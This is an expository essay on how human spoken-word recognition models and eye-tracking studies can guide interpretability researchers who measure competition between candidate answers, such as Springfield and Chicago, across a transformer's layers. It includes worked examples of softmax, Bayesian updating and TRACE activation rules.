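# Measuring competition between candidate answers inside language models, with human word recognition as the guide

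## What competition between candidates means in people and in language models

Spoken word recognition is how a listener identifies a known word in a stream of sound. Speech arrives over time and many words begin alike, so for a fraction of a second the sound usually fits several words at once. The first part of "beaker", for example, also fits "beetle". Psychologists call the words that still fit candidates. When the spoken word is "beaker", "beaker" is the target, the correct candidate, and "beetle" is a competitor, a wrong candidate that the input partly supports. *Tracking the Time Course of Spoken Word Recognition Using Eye Movements* (Allopenna, Magnuson and Tanenhaus, 1998) reports an experiment that used this pair and the rhyme "speaker", and recorded where listeners looked as they heard the word.

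Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, draw similar graphs for language models. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word the model favours at each layer. For example, when a model completes "The capital of Illinois is", Chicago, the state's largest city, may be ahead in the middle layers. By the last layer Springfield has overtaken it, and the model gives the right answer. When the strengths of the two words are plotted against layer, the curves cross, much as a listener's curves for "beaker" and "beetle" separate at the "k". This makes it natural to write that Springfield beat Chicago, or that the model suppressed Chicago.

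The word "compete" covers quite different situations. Two applicants for one job compete without affecting each other, while two wrestlers compete by pushing each other. Both kinds of competition would produce a pair of crossing curves, so the curves alone can't distinguish them. *Universal Features in Phonological Neighbor Networks* reports a consensus among psychologists that listeners process speech continuously, that words in memory become active according to how well they match the sound and how common they are, and that active words compete for recognition. But the leading models differ on whether one active word affects another. Because each model specifies its mechanism, these models are useful for learning the difference before turning to networks whose mechanism nobody designed.

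### The cohort model

In 1978 William Marslen-Wilson and Alan Welsh published the first version of what became the cohort model. Marslen-Wilson revised it in *Functional parallelism in spoken word-recognition* (1987). Both versions divide recognition into three functions. Access maps the incoming sound onto the stored forms of words. Selection finds the form that best fits the sound. Integration fits the word's meaning and grammar into the sentence.

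The model had to explain how quickly people recognize words. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it, or press a button when they hear a given word, recognize ordinary words in sentences about 200 milliseconds after the word begins. Marslen-Wilson estimated that listeners have heard roughly two phonemes (the consonants and vowels of a language) by then, and that in a 20,000-word dictionary of American English, more than 40 words on average still fit after two phonemes. Neither the sound nor the sentence alone could have identified the word by that point, so several candidates must be available together, early enough for the sentence to help choose among them.

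The 1978 model gives every word in memory its own recognition unit. The first 100 to 150 milliseconds of a word activate the units for all words with that beginning, which form the cohort. Each active unit continues to check the sound and the sentence, and a mismatch with either removes it from the cohort. Membership is all or none. The listener recognizes the word when only one candidate remains. When "trespass" is heard on its own, this happens at the "p", which distinguishes it from "tress" and "trestle". If the sentence has already excluded those two, the listener can recognize "trespass" at the first "s".

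Candidates in the cohort model do not affect one another directly. "Trestle" leaves the cohort because it no longer fits the sound, and it would leave at the same instant in a language without the word "trespass". Yet the moment of recognition depends heavily on the other candidates. Listeners can recognise "trespass" at the "p" because no other candidate still fits the sound by then. Marslen-Wilson tested this with 60 three-syllable words in which listeners had to detect a given phoneme. The distance from that phoneme to the recognition point, worked out from the dictionary, correlated at 0.89 with response time. So competitors can have a large and systematic influence on when a listener recognises a word without acting on that word directly. *Word Recognition, Competition, and Activation in a Model of Visually Grounded Speech* (Havard, Chevrot and Besacier, 2019) also describes the cohort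 model as having no active competition as such, because a word's strength depends on its match with the sound.

A second set of experiments used invented words such as "trenker", which stops being a possible English word at the "k". Listeners rejected these about 450 milliseconds after the last sound that fitted any real word. The delay did not depend on whether one real word or more than 70 had been possible up to that point. Marslen-Wilson used this result to argue against theories in which the listener searches a list one word at a time, since that search should slow down as the list grows. The result also suggests that counting competitors may not be a reliable way to detect competition, because the number of candidates may not affect response time even in a model where recognition depends on all of them.

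Researchers later abandoned the all-or-none rule. In sentences, listeners miss more than 70% of mispronunciations that change a single feature of one sound, such as voicing, whereas a strict matching rule would have eliminated the intended word. Context does not eliminate words either. Listeners took 27 milliseconds longer to detect "guitar" in "John buried the guitar" than in a normal sentence, and another 22 milliseconds in "John drank the guitar", but they made almost no errors.

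The most telling evidence came from pairs like "captain" and "captive", which share their sounds up to the "t". Listeners heard one of these words while deciding whether a string of letters on a screen was a real word. Just before the point where the two words diverge, hearing either one sped up decisions about both "ship", which goes with "captain", and "guard", which goes with "captive". The gain was larger for "ship", whichever word was being spoken, because "captain" is more common. By the end of the word, only the associate of the spoken word had an advantage. A model in which candidates are simply in or out cannot explain the early difference between "ship" and "guard".

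The 1987 version therefore gives each candidate an activation, a level that reflects how well the word fits the sound and that rises faster for common words. A word is selected as the differences between these levels grow. Context no longer changes activations; it acts later, by influencing which meaning fills the open place in the sentence. Marslen-Wilson writes of competition between candidates and predicts that a rare word with a common competitor will be slow to recognise. Neither word directly affects the other's activation in this account, and the delay occurs because the common word is more active when the decisive sound arrives and takes longer to fall below the rare one.

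### TRACE

*The TRACE Model of Speech Perception* (McClelland and Elman, 1986) describes a computer simulation in which candidates compete directly. TRACE consists of many simple units, each representing the hypothesis that a certain feature, phoneme or word occurs at a certain moment. The units form three levels, with features at the bottom, phonemes above them and words at the top. In the version meant for word recognition, the feature level receives artificial speech in slices of 25 milliseconds, described along seven dimensions such as voicing and loudness. The phoneme level has units for 15 phonemes, and the word level has units for a little over 200 words. Each level has copies of its units for successive moments.

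Connections between levels are excitatory, so an active "k" unit raises the activation of words that contain it, and an active word raises the activation of its phonemes. Units within a level inhibit each other, so two word units that cover the same stretch of speech lower each other's activation, more strongly the more they overlap in time.

At each step a unit adds up what reaches it. Write E for the total excitation and I for the total inhibition, each already multiplied by its connection strengths. The net input is

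n = E − I

and the activation a changes to a new value a′:

a′ = a − d(a − r) + n(M − a), if n is positive
a′ = a − d(a − r) + n(a − m), if n is negative

Here r is the resting level, 0, to which the unit's activation returns at a decay rate d; M is the ceiling, 1; and m is the floor, −0.3. McClelland and Elman describe the rule in words and take the exact function from an earlier model of printed words by McClelland and David Rumelhart. The brackets at the end make each push smaller as the activation nears its limit. Units send signals only while their activation is above zero, and between words the signal is the square of the activation. Squaring favours a single strong candidate over many weak ones, so one word at 0.5 sends a signal of 0.25, while ten words at 0.1 send a total of only 0.1.

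One step with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose "beaker" has an activation of 0.5 and "beetle" has 0.4. Both receive excitation of 0.10 from below, the strength of inhibition between words is 0.5, and there is no decay. "Beaker" receives inhibition of 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.08, so its net input is 0.02 and it rises to 0.51. "Beetle" receives inhibition of 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.125, so its net input is −0.025 and it falls to about 0.38, even though the sound supports both words equally. Without "beaker" in the network, the same sound would raise "beetle" to 0.46. In TRACE, then, candidates affect one another directly, and how a candidate's activation changes depends on which others are active.

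In one simulation, the input began with a sound halfway between "b" and "p" and continued with "lug". The model's vocabulary included "plug", "plus", "blush" and "blood". At the word level, "plug" became clearly more active than the other words only after the final "g", and its feedback then raised "p" over "b" at the phoneme level. McClelland and Elman found that most settings altered only the size or timing of such effects, except for the strength of inhibition within a level. If that is too high, slight early differences determine the model's choice, and later sounds can no longer correct it.

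TRACE needs a rule to convert activations into responses. Psychologists call a stated connection between hidden strength and something measurable a linking hypothesis. McClelland and Elman use a choice rule that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each candidate gets a response strength S = eᵏᵃ, where a is its activation and k is a constant, and the probability of choosing it is its S divided by the sum of S over all the alternatives. Competition can therefore lower a word's probability in two ways: another unit can inhibit the word, or another word's strength can grow and increase the denominator. Someone who saw only the response probabilities could not tell which had happened.

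Researchers disagree about whether candidate words inhibit each other in people. Marslen-Wilson objected that if "captain" and "captive" inhibited each other until their sounds diverged, neither should show much early activation, whereas his experiments found that both did. This objection is weaker than it seems, because he didn't test it in a simulation, and under the squared rule two weakly active words barely inhibit each other. Davis, in *The Cohort Model of Auditory Word Recognition*, cites a finding against TRACE that is harder to answer. Hearing "cabin" in place of "cabbage" impairs recognition of the intended word about as much as hearing "bandin" in place of "bandage". If words inhibited each other, "cabin" should do more harm, because "bandin" is not a word and has no unit that could inhibit "bandage". Davis also cites eye-movement results that fit TRACE better than the cohort model,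 in which listeners who hear "beaker" look at a picture of a speaker. Those results bear on which words become active, but not on whether an active word then inhibits another.

### Ratios and probabilities

The neighbourhood activation model, which Luce and Pisoni (1998), in *Recognizing spoken words*, proposed, manages without inhibition or even a time course. (Paul Luce, its co-author, is not the Luce of the choice rule.) A word's neighbours are the words that sound like it, usually those that differ by one phoneme. The model combines how intelligible the word is, how easily listeners confuse it with its neighbours, and how common all of them are:

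P(correct) = (p × f) / (p × f + sum of pₙ × fₙ over the neighbours)

In the formula, p is the probability that listeners hear the phonemes of the spoken word correctly, pₙ is the probability that they hear a given neighbour's phonemes instead, and f and fₙ are the frequencies of the spoken word and that neighbour. The probabilities come from the mistakes people make when identifying speech in noise.

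Suppose a word's p × f is 6 and its two neighbours contribute 2 each. The total is 10, so listeners should identify the word 60% of the time. A third neighbour contributing 2 would raise the total to 12 and lower the figure to 50%, though the word's own term would still be 6. Neighbours affect identification only by enlarging the total, so candidates here have no direct effect on one another.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that words with many close neighbours are harder to recognise, and this formula accounts for it. So does TRACE, an interactive model. *Phonetic categorization in phonological lexical neighborhoods* describes how such models derive the neighbourhood effect from inhibition and excitation between units. Since the formula explains the effect without inhibition, the effect alone cannot show whether candidates inhibit one another.

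Shortlist makes the same contrast inside a single research programme. Dennis Norris's original model of 1994 resembled TRACE at the word level, with inhibitory links among a small set of the best-fitting words. Norris and McQueen (2008), in *Shortlist B*, then replaced the network with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Words in Shortlist B have no activations and there is no inhibition between them. The model computes

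P(word | evidence) = P(evidence | word) × P(word) / sum of the same product over all words

P(word) is the prior, the word's probability before the new evidence, and comes from word frequency. P(evidence | word) is the likelihood, the probability of hearing this sound if that word is being spoken. To estimate the likelihood, Norris and McQueen used a large gating study, in which Dutch listeners heard longer and longer beginnings of pairs of sounds and guessed each time what they were hearing.

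Suppose a listener has heard enough of a word to give "beaker" and "beetle" a probability of 0.48 each and "speaker" 0.04. The next sound resembles a "k". Its likelihood is 0.9 if the word is "beaker" or "speaker", which have a "k" at that point, and 0.1 if the word is "beetle".

| Candidate | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaker | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.84 |
| beetle | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.09 |
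| speaker | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.516, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability of "beetle" has fallen sharply and that of "beaker" has risen sharply. The calculation includes no inhibition, though a plot of the two would look like a contest that "beetle" lost. "Beaker" is twelve times as probable as "speaker" both before and after the sound, because the sound fitted them equally well.

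If we delete "beaker" from the vocabulary and repeat the step, the other two words start at 0.92 and 0.08, in the same proportion as before, and "beetle" ends at 0.57, compared with 0.09 when "beaker" was present. The final ratio of "beetle" to "speaker" is 4 to 3 with or without "beaker", so a researcher who concluded from this rise that the target had been holding the competitor down would be wrong.

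The early lead of "captain" over "captive" works in the same way. *Temporal Predictive Codes for Spoken Words in Auditory Cortex* gives their frequencies as 71 and 8 per million. Once the sound fits those two words equally and no others, their probabilities are their shares of their combined frequency, 0.899 and 0.101.

Shortlist B compares whole sequences of words when it processes continuous speech. The phrase "the catalogue in a library" contains stretches that sound like "cattle", "login" and "eye". In the 1994 model, those words and the intended ones inhibit each other wherever they overlap. In Shortlist B, the candidates form a lattice of possible routes through the phrase, and the model calculates each route's probability. Norris and McQueen regard the two as different algorithms for finding the sequence of words that best matches the input. If they are right, even a perfect match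 between a model and a listener's choices would not show whether candidate words inhibit each other.

### How a transformer arrives at a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long. It then runs these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Most layers have two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so when the model predicts what follows "The capital of Illinois is", it can use what it computed at "Illinois" and "capital". The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and these blocks seem to be involved in much of a model's recall of facts.

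Neither block replaces the vector at its position. Each reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result:

x′ = x + output of the block

The running vector x is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding a vector that points the opposite way.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final state of the residual stream and measures how far it points along each token's vector. The result is the token's logit, its score. A function called softmax turns logits z into probabilities:

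P(token) = eᶻ / sum of eᶻ over the whole vocabulary

This is TRACE's readout formula with logits in place of activations. The "temperature" that users of language models can adjust divides every logit, so it acts as 1/k. The probabilities don't determine which token is chosen, because a program can either draw a token at random in proportion to them or always take the most probable one. Norris and McQueen point out the same difference between the two psychological models. In the neighbourhood model, a value of 0.95 means that the listener gives that word 95% of the time, while in Shortlist B the listener gives it every time.

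The similarity with TRACE ends at the readout. A transformer has no unit assigned to Chicago at each layer, and nobody built in a connection from Springfield to Chicago. Both candidates are directions in one shared vector, along with everything else the model has computed at that position. A single block can add a vector that raises Springfield and lowers Chicago at once, while slightly shifting the logits of thousands of other tokens. The model also does not have to settle on a candidate before the last layer. Researchers measure Chicago's strength at layer 20 with a lens, a method that turns the residual stream at a middle layer into scores for vocabulary tokens, and the model may not use those scores.

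The additive design gives researchers a large advantage over psychologists, who can't divide a listener's response into the contributions of separate parts. The final vector is a sum, so the final logit is nearly a sum too. If the researcher holds the last rescaling fixed, Chicago's logit splits into a contribution from each block, some of which may be negative.

### Loss of share, suppression and inhibition

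When a competitor's curve goes down, the competitor may have lost share, some component may have suppressed it, or another candidate may have inhibited it. Articles about language models often use these terms loosely, but the three claims are distinct and need different evidence.

Loss of share is a fall in a candidate's probability that happens only because other candidates became more probable. Softmax produces it automatically, since probabilities must add up to 1. Suppression happens when the output of a network component, such as an attention or feed-forward block, lowers the candidate's logit relative to neutral reference tokens, which are unrelated to the question. The table shows both, with invented logits for a three-token vocabulary.

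| | Chicago logit | Springfield logit | Neutral logit | Chicago | Springfield | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Later, if Springfield gains 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 12% | 88% | 0.2% |
| Later, if Chicago loses 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11% | 84% | 4.2% |

Chicago's probability falls from 72% to 11% or 12% in both cases. If Springfield gained, Chicago's score is still 4 above the neutral token's. If Chicago lost, that gap shrank from 4 to 1, and the block that caused the change suppressed Chicago. The neutral token's probability distinguishes the two cases, because it drops when Springfield gains and rises when Chicago loses. The difference between Chicago's and Springfield's scores does not, since Springfield ends up 2 ahead either way.

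Chicago's logit needs to be compared with a reference token's because logits have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If a block subtracts 2 from every logit, a plot of Chicago's raw logit shows a clear dip even though the probabilities are the same. The Bayesian step has the same property. Multiplying all three likelihoods by ten doesn't change the results, so one can equally describe "beetle" as losing support or the other two as gaining it.

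Inhibition is a fall in one candidate's strength, compared with where it would otherwise have been, caused by another candidate being active. Strength has to be measured against neutral tokens because every loss of share involves a rival's gain, so a measure based on share would count every loss as inhibition. Suppression alone does not establish inhibition. A feed-forward block that lowers Chicago may be responding to the word "capital" in the text, and would have done the same in a model with no information about Springfield. That is close to the cohort model, where "trestle" drops out because the input no longer matches it. Or the block may be responding to signs of Springfield already present in the residual stream, which would be close to TRACE. The two blocks could produce identical curves and identical negative contributions to Chicago's logit. To tell them apart, a researcher has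 to change how active Springfield is, while changing as little else as possible, and see whether Chicago moves relative to the neutral tokens.

A candidate can also be inhibited while its activation rises. In the TRACE step above, "beaker" rose from 0.5 to 0.51, but it would have reached 0.55 without inhibition from "beetle". The equivalent in a transformer would be a block that adds less support for Chicago when Springfield is active than it otherwise would. Chicago's logit might still rise at every layer, with no negative contribution from any block, so a search for drops or negative contributions would miss the inhibition.

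## How eye-tracking experiments measure competition between words

Psychologists can't observe the activation of "beetle" in a listener's mind, so they have to infer it from the listener's behavior. Where the listener looks is one of the most informative behaviors they have found. When people hear a word with a few pictures in front of them, their eyes move within a fraction of a second to pictures whose names fit the sound so far, usually without their noticing.

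Cooper reported in 1974 that people listening to a story tend to look at pictures related to what they are hearing. Few researchers pursued this until 1995, when Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues independently developed a similar method, now called the visual world paradigm. Tanenhaus, Magnuson and colleagues (2000) give several reasons for its popularity in *Eye Movements and Lexical Access in Spoken-Language Comprehension*. Eye movements provide a continuous record without interrupting the speech, and participants don't have to make judgements about language, such as whether a string of sounds is a word.

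Inferring the activation of "beetle" from looks at a picture of a beetle requires a linking hypothesis about how the two are related. Tanenhaus and colleagues argue that every behavioural measure needs such a hypothesis, although researchers often leave it unstated. The visual world paradigm is a useful case because its linking hypothesis is written as a set of equations, and because psychologists have argued about it for more than twenty years.

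### Four pictures and a spoken word

In the experiment with "beaker" and "beetle", Allopenna and colleagues sat each of 12 students in front of a screen with a cross in the middle and four line drawings around it, for example a beaker, a beetle, a speaker and a carriage. The student looked at the cross, heard "Pick up the beaker", clicked on the beaker and then followed a second instruction on where to move it. A camera on a lightweight helmet recorded the direction of gaze every 33 milliseconds.

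The carriage is a baseline. People glance around a screen whatever they hear, so looks to the beetle are evidence that listeners considered the word "beetle" only if they outnumber looks to the carriage, whose name sounds nothing like "beaker".

The design made it hard to guess the instruction in advance. A quarter of the trials showed all four kinds of picture, a quarter left out the rhyme, a quarter left out the onset competitor (the word with the same beginning) and a quarter left out both. Any picture could be the one named, so seeing a beaker next to a beetle didn't help participants predict which one would be named. The experimenter who read the instructions aloud couldn't see the screen. Each participant did 96 trials, for a total of 1,152. The researchers discarded 42 trials because the eye tracker had slipped, or the participant had looked away from the cross too early or never looked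 at the target.

For every frame after the start of the word, the researchers then calculated the proportion of trials on which participants were looking at each picture. Looks to the target and the onset competitor rose together from about 200 milliseconds and diverged at about 400. The words lasted 375 milliseconds on average and an eye movement takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to prepare, so the divergence at 400 reflects what listeners had heard by roughly the middle of the word. Looks to the rhyme began shortly after 300 milliseconds. They peaked lower than looks to the onset competitor but lasted longer. By 700 milliseconds, participants looked at the onset competitor, the beetle, no more often than at the unrelated carriage.

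The early looks to "beetle" confirmed what other methods had found, but the looks to "speaker" were new. Earlier studies had found that hearing "beaker" speeds up responses to "insect", which is related to "beetle", but does not reliably speed up responses to "stereo", which is related to "speaker". Those results had supported the cohort model, in which only words with the right beginning become candidates. The evidence for the rhyme is weaker than the evidence for the onset competitor. The difference between the onset competitor and baseline was highly significant (p = 0.0001). The rhyme's difference from baseline was smaller (p = 0.01), and it just missed significance at the usual 0.05 level when the researchers counted only first looks on trials with all four kinds of picture.

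### The same pictures with a fragment of the word

Listeners might have looked at the speaker only because they had just four pictures to choose from. They could have noticed that "speaker" sounds more like "beaker" than "carriage" does, even if "speaker" never becomes active in ordinary listening. Allopenna and colleagues tested this with gating. Six students saw the same displays but at first heard only the beginning of the word, up to just after the start of the vowel. They touched the picture they thought was being named, then heard a fragment 40 milliseconds longer and chose again, continuing through eight to ten fragment lengths.

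Participants chose the target and the onset competitor equally often after the shortest fragments, and favoured the target from the third fragment on. Nobody chose the rhyme or the unrelated picture, and participants looked at the rhyme no more than at the unrelated picture at any fragment length. If the small display had produced the rhyme effect in the first experiment, it should have produced one here too.

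This argument has to explain why the rhyme effect should disappear with fragments, and TRACE offers an explanation. Gating repeats the beginning of the word many times, which makes that beginning unusually clear and gives words that share it a large lead. In the simulation, "speaker" still became slightly more active than an unrelated word on the longer fragments, but not by enough to attract extra looks. Allopenna and colleagues concede that the result does not fully rule out an influence of the display. With six participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small number of extra looks to the rhyme.

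The gating experiment also showed that even when participants touched the target, they had often looked at the onset competitor first, which their final choices alone would not reveal.

### From activations to looks

To compare the curves with TRACE, the researchers gave the model a vocabulary of 268 words and ran it on the experiment's eight target words, each preceded by "the". This produced an activation for every word at every processing cycle. They matched the average length of a phoneme in the recordings to its length in the model, which made one cycle equal to about 11 milliseconds of speech. They then converted the activations into predicted looks.

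The first two steps are the choice rule that McClelland and Elman had used, applied to a short list. Each pictured word's activation a becomes a response strength S = eᵏᵃ, and the word's share L is that strength divided by the total for the pictured words only. All 268 words affect one another inside TRACE, but only the four on the screen enter the sum. The third step multiplies each share by a scaling factor, the highest activation among the four words at that moment divided by the highest at any moment in the simulation:

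predicted looks = L × (highest activation now / highest activation ever)

Without the scaling factor, the rule would make wrong predictions at the start of the word. All four activations are zero then, so every S is 1 and each picture gets a 25% share, but participants are still looking at the cross. The scaling factor is zero at that point, so the predicted looks are zero too. The last step shifts all the curves about 200 milliseconds later to allow for the time an eye movement takes.

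Suppose the activations at some moment are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, with k set to 7. *TRACE-ing fixations in the Visual World Paradigm* (Magnuson, 2025) reports that the highest average activation in the simulations was 0.59, so the scaling factor is 0.5 / 0.59, or 0.85.

| Picture | Activation | S | Share of the four | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaker | 0.5 | 33.1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| beetle | 0.3 | 8.2 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
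| speaker | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| carriage | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The remaining 0.15 is the predicted proportion of trials on which the participant is still looking at the cross.

The middle step is a softmax over a restricted set. Interpretability researchers do the same when they convert the logits of a few candidate answers, such as Springfield and Chicago, into probabilities that add up to 1, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Two properties of this softmax matter for reading the curves.

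The constant k determines how strongly a difference in activation affects the shares. With k at 1 instead of 7, the same four activations give shares of 0.32, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.21, which is close to a four-way tie. The shares also depend on which pictures are on the screen. If we replace the beetle with a second unrelated picture whose name has an activation of 0.1, the beaker's share rises from 73% to 85%. The activation of "beaker" has not changed, but the beetle is no longer there to draw looks away from the beaker.

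### What the close fit established

Across all four pictures and the first 30 video frames, the predictions accounted for 99% of the variation in looks (r² = 0.99). Much of that variation is the rise in the proportion of looks to the target, from nearly zero to nearly one. Almost any sensible model would predict a rise, so the separate figures for each kind of picture are more informative.

| r² for | k rising over time | k fixed at 7 |
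|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Onset competitor | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Rhyme | 0.87 | 0.57 |

In the better-fitting version, k starts low and rises along an S-shaped curve as the word goes on. The researchers compared this to a decision criterion that relaxes with time, but they chose it because it fit best. A rising k greatly reduces the shares of weak candidates. If the four activations above stayed the same while k rose from 1 to 7, the share of "beetle" would fall from 26% to 18% and that of "speaker" from 21% to 4%. On a graph, "beaker" would appear to be suppressing its rivals, although only the rule for converting activations into shares had changed.

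Magnuson, who published the original experiment with two colleagues, counts four adjustable quantities in the link: k, the steepness of k's rise, the scaling factor and the time shift. The team chose their values by trial and error. He argues that the fit still means something, because TRACE could have failed. The neighbourhood activation model treats "beetle"-like and "speaker"-like competitors alike if they differ from the target by one phoneme, and the cohort model leaves out rhymes. Even before the link was applied, TRACE produced an early, strong onset competitor and a later, weaker rhyme, as in the data. His argument seems right for the order and rough size of the curves, which come from the model, but the close numerical match depends a good deal on k.

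The fit provides very little evidence about inhibition between words, and Allopenna and colleagues acknowledged that they had not evaluated its role. They ran TRACE with inhibition switched on and did not compare it with a version without inhibition. "Beetle" declines in TRACE because of decay and inhibition, and in the cohort model because it no longer matches the sound. Either process could produce the curve that the eye tracker recorded.

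Magnuson notes that Norris and McQueen used Shortlist B, which has no inhibition, to simulate the results of a later visual-world experiment. They borrowed most of the same link, including the 200-millisecond shift and the restriction to pictured words. Models with and without inhibition can therefore both produce the rise and fall of visual-world curves. A test for inhibition has to change how active one of the words is, as Delphine Dahan and colleagues did by splicing together recordings of different words.

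### Eyes move in jumps

Activation in TRACE changes smoothly, but eyes rest on one thing for a while and then jump to another. In 2005 Dennis Norris argued that, because of this mismatch, the simulations lacked a proper theory of the behaviour. If the model gives two pictures equal probabilities at every moment, he wrote, it implies that "the subjects' eyes flicker randomly from picture to picture", which they don't.

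Magnuson replies that this confuses the chance of starting an eye movement with the chance of already looking at something. Suppose that at 350 milliseconds half of participants are looking at the beaker and half at the beetle. The two curves meet at 0.5, even though nobody's eyes have flickered between the objects. The predictions are about the proportion of trials on which participants look at each object, and psychologists often use averages of this kind. Norris's own later simulations with McQueen also compared predicted proportions with average looks.

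The reply answers the charge that the model predicts flickering eyes. It leaves open whether a process made of jumps, averaged over many trials, gives back the activations that drove it. Magnuson tested this by simulating individual looks. At each time step the simulated participant either keeps looking at the same place or makes a new decision, and the chance of a new decision grows with the time t since the last one:

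P(new decision) = θ × (t / h)ˢ

h is the length of the waiting window, s sets how sharply the chance rises towards the end of it, and θ is a constant that makes the probabilities over the whole window add up to 1. He used h = 400 and s = 2, which make a new decision a quarter as likely halfway through the window as at the end. At each decision, the program picks one of the four pictures or the cross at random, with probabilities proportional to their current strengths. It can pick the one the eyes are already on.

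He ran 100 trials for each of 12 simulated participants. In the simplest version, he used TRACE's activations directly, without the choice rule and its adjustable parameters. The averaged looks still closely resembled the human data. Looks to the onset competitor rose early, while looks to the rhyme rose later and less. The waiting window itself delayed the looks, which removed much of the need for a separate 200-millisecond shift.

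But the looks differed from the activations. The onset competitor's activation was near zero by 600 milliseconds, but simulated participants kept looking at its picture because they had not yet made a new decision. The size of the apparent competition also depended on the waiting window, even though the activations were identical every time. The onset competitor seemed to compete more strongly when Magnuson shortened the window to 300 milliseconds, and much of the apparent competition disappeared when he lengthened it to 500 or 800 milliseconds.

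McMurray (2023), in *I'm not sure that curve means what you think it means*, ran more elaborate simulations and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. He too started from known activation curves and generated looks from them, one after another. Even under the simplest assumptions, the resulting curves were systematically biased and much noisier than the true ones. The two authors differ in emphasis more than in their findings. A distorted curve is good enough to show whether rhymes become active at all, or whether they do so later than onset competitors. It may not be good enough to show whether competition is weaker in one group of people than in another, since people with the same activations but slower eye movements would produce a lower curve.

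Averaging over trials causes a further difficulty that no model of eye movements can remove. A smooth average curve is weak evidence that activation changed smoothly on any single trial. Suppose a listener is always fully committed to one word and switches abruptly from "beetle" to "beaker", at a time that varies across trials between 300 and 500 milliseconds. The average would shift gradually from one word to the other, just as it would if both activations had changed gradually on every trial.

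### A look may be a decision

The account so far assumes that any increase in activation makes a look more likely. Teruya (2018), in *Deciding to Look*, proposes instead that the eyes move only when a word's activation passes a threshold, which can vary with the situation. In two experiments in Japanese, one with natural speech and one with synthesised speech, pictures of onset competitors drew more looks than unrelated pictures only when the competitor and the spoken word shared their first consonant, vowel and next consonant. Sharing only the first two sounds, as "negi" (green onion) and "neko" (cat) do, was not enough. TRACE, adapted to Japanese, predicted extra looks for any amount of overlap.

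The English results may differ from this because most of the English pairs overlapped by more. Seven of the eight pairs that Allopenna and colleagues used, such as "pickle" and "picture", share at least their first three sounds, and the exception is "beaker" and "beetle". The timing fits a threshold less well. Looks to the English competitors began to exceed the baseline at 200 to 300 milliseconds, and allowing for the time it takes to move the eyes, those first looks could reflect only a sound or two. The threshold may therefore vary between experiments, as Teruya suggests, but a variable threshold is also harder to refute.

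If activation must reach a threshold before it affects where people look, a lack of extra looks to a competitor doesn't show that the competitor was inactive. Its activation could have risen and fallen without ever reaching the threshold.

People can also deliberately hold back their looks. In *Eye-Movement Suppression in the Visual World Paradigm*, participants told not to move their eyes looked at the pictures much less than participants who could look freely. The researchers conclude that looking can be largely independent of successful comprehension, and that eye movements are more like a deliberate response, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, than like a brain recording. Nobody in the beaker experiment received such an extreme instruction, but the result is still a reason not to treat a late or low curve as proof of slow or poor understanding.

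### The pictures influence the listener

The 1998 link assumes that words throughout the vocabulary become active, and that the four pictures only determine which of them can attract a look. A sceptic could object that participants might have held the four names in memory and compared the sound with those, bypassing normal word recognition. They had learned the pictures' names beforehand, saw the same pictures repeatedly, and had about two seconds to inspect each display before the first instruction.

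Tanenhaus and colleagues tested whether participants merely compare the sound with the names of the pictures on the screen. Participants had never seen the pictures before, no picture appeared twice, and the display came on only half a second before the instruction. When the word was "bench", they looked more at a bed than at a bell, whose name is much less common. This difference began at about 267 milliseconds, before the three words could be told apart by sound. In a second experiment, with no similar-sounding pictures on the screen, participants took 563 milliseconds to look at a target with a common name and 625 for one with a rare name. If they had merely compared the sound with four names in memory, how common the words are should have had little effect, and earlier studies had found that such effects shrink or vanish when people choose from a fixed list. Words that are not on the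 screen can also affect where people look, which is difficult to explain if listeners consider only the pictures.

These results show that the general vocabulary matters, but the display may still affect activation. Chabal, Hayakawa and Marian (2022), in *Language is activated by visual input regardless of memory demands or capacity*, conclude from two eye-tracking experiments that seeing an object automatically activates its name. If so, the picture of the beetle already partly activates "beetle" before the experimenter speaks. Participants in the earlier studies said that they did not name the pictures to themselves, but people can't reliably report automatic processes.

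A picture's appearance also affects how much people look at it. *Looking at the rope when looking for the snake* reports that people who heard the first sounds of "snake" looked more at a rope than at a couch or an umbrella. "Rope" sounds nothing like "snake", so these looks came from the rope's visual resemblance to a snake. An unrelated picture is therefore a fair baseline only if it looks as much like the target as the competitor does.

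### Stating and testing the link for a language model

A researcher can read a language model's internal state at every layer directly as a list of numbers, without the delay or waiting window of eye tracking. Running the model again on the same text gives essentially the same numbers. But a curve labelled "strength of Chicago" still depends on the researcher's choice of lens, tokens to compare and temperature. Those choices make up a linking hypothesis, whether or not the article states them.

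The scaling step needs to be stated because it can make a preference look clear when both candidates are very improbable. Suppose that at an early layer the lens gives Springfield a logit of 2, Chicago 1 and the word "the" 9. A softmax over the two cities gives them 73% and 27%, but over all three tokens, both cities are below 0.1%. Allopenna and colleagues dealt with the same problem by multiplying the probabilities by the ratio of current to peak activation. That won't work for logits, because they have no fixed zero. Researchers can instead report the candidates' total probability in the full vocabulary alongside the curves.

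It is easier to tell with language models than with people whether the display only limits which candidates are measured or also affects the competition. If the researcher picks Springfield and Chicago after the model has run, the choice can't have affected the computation, but listing the two cities as options in the prompt can, much as a picture of a beetle may activate "beetle".

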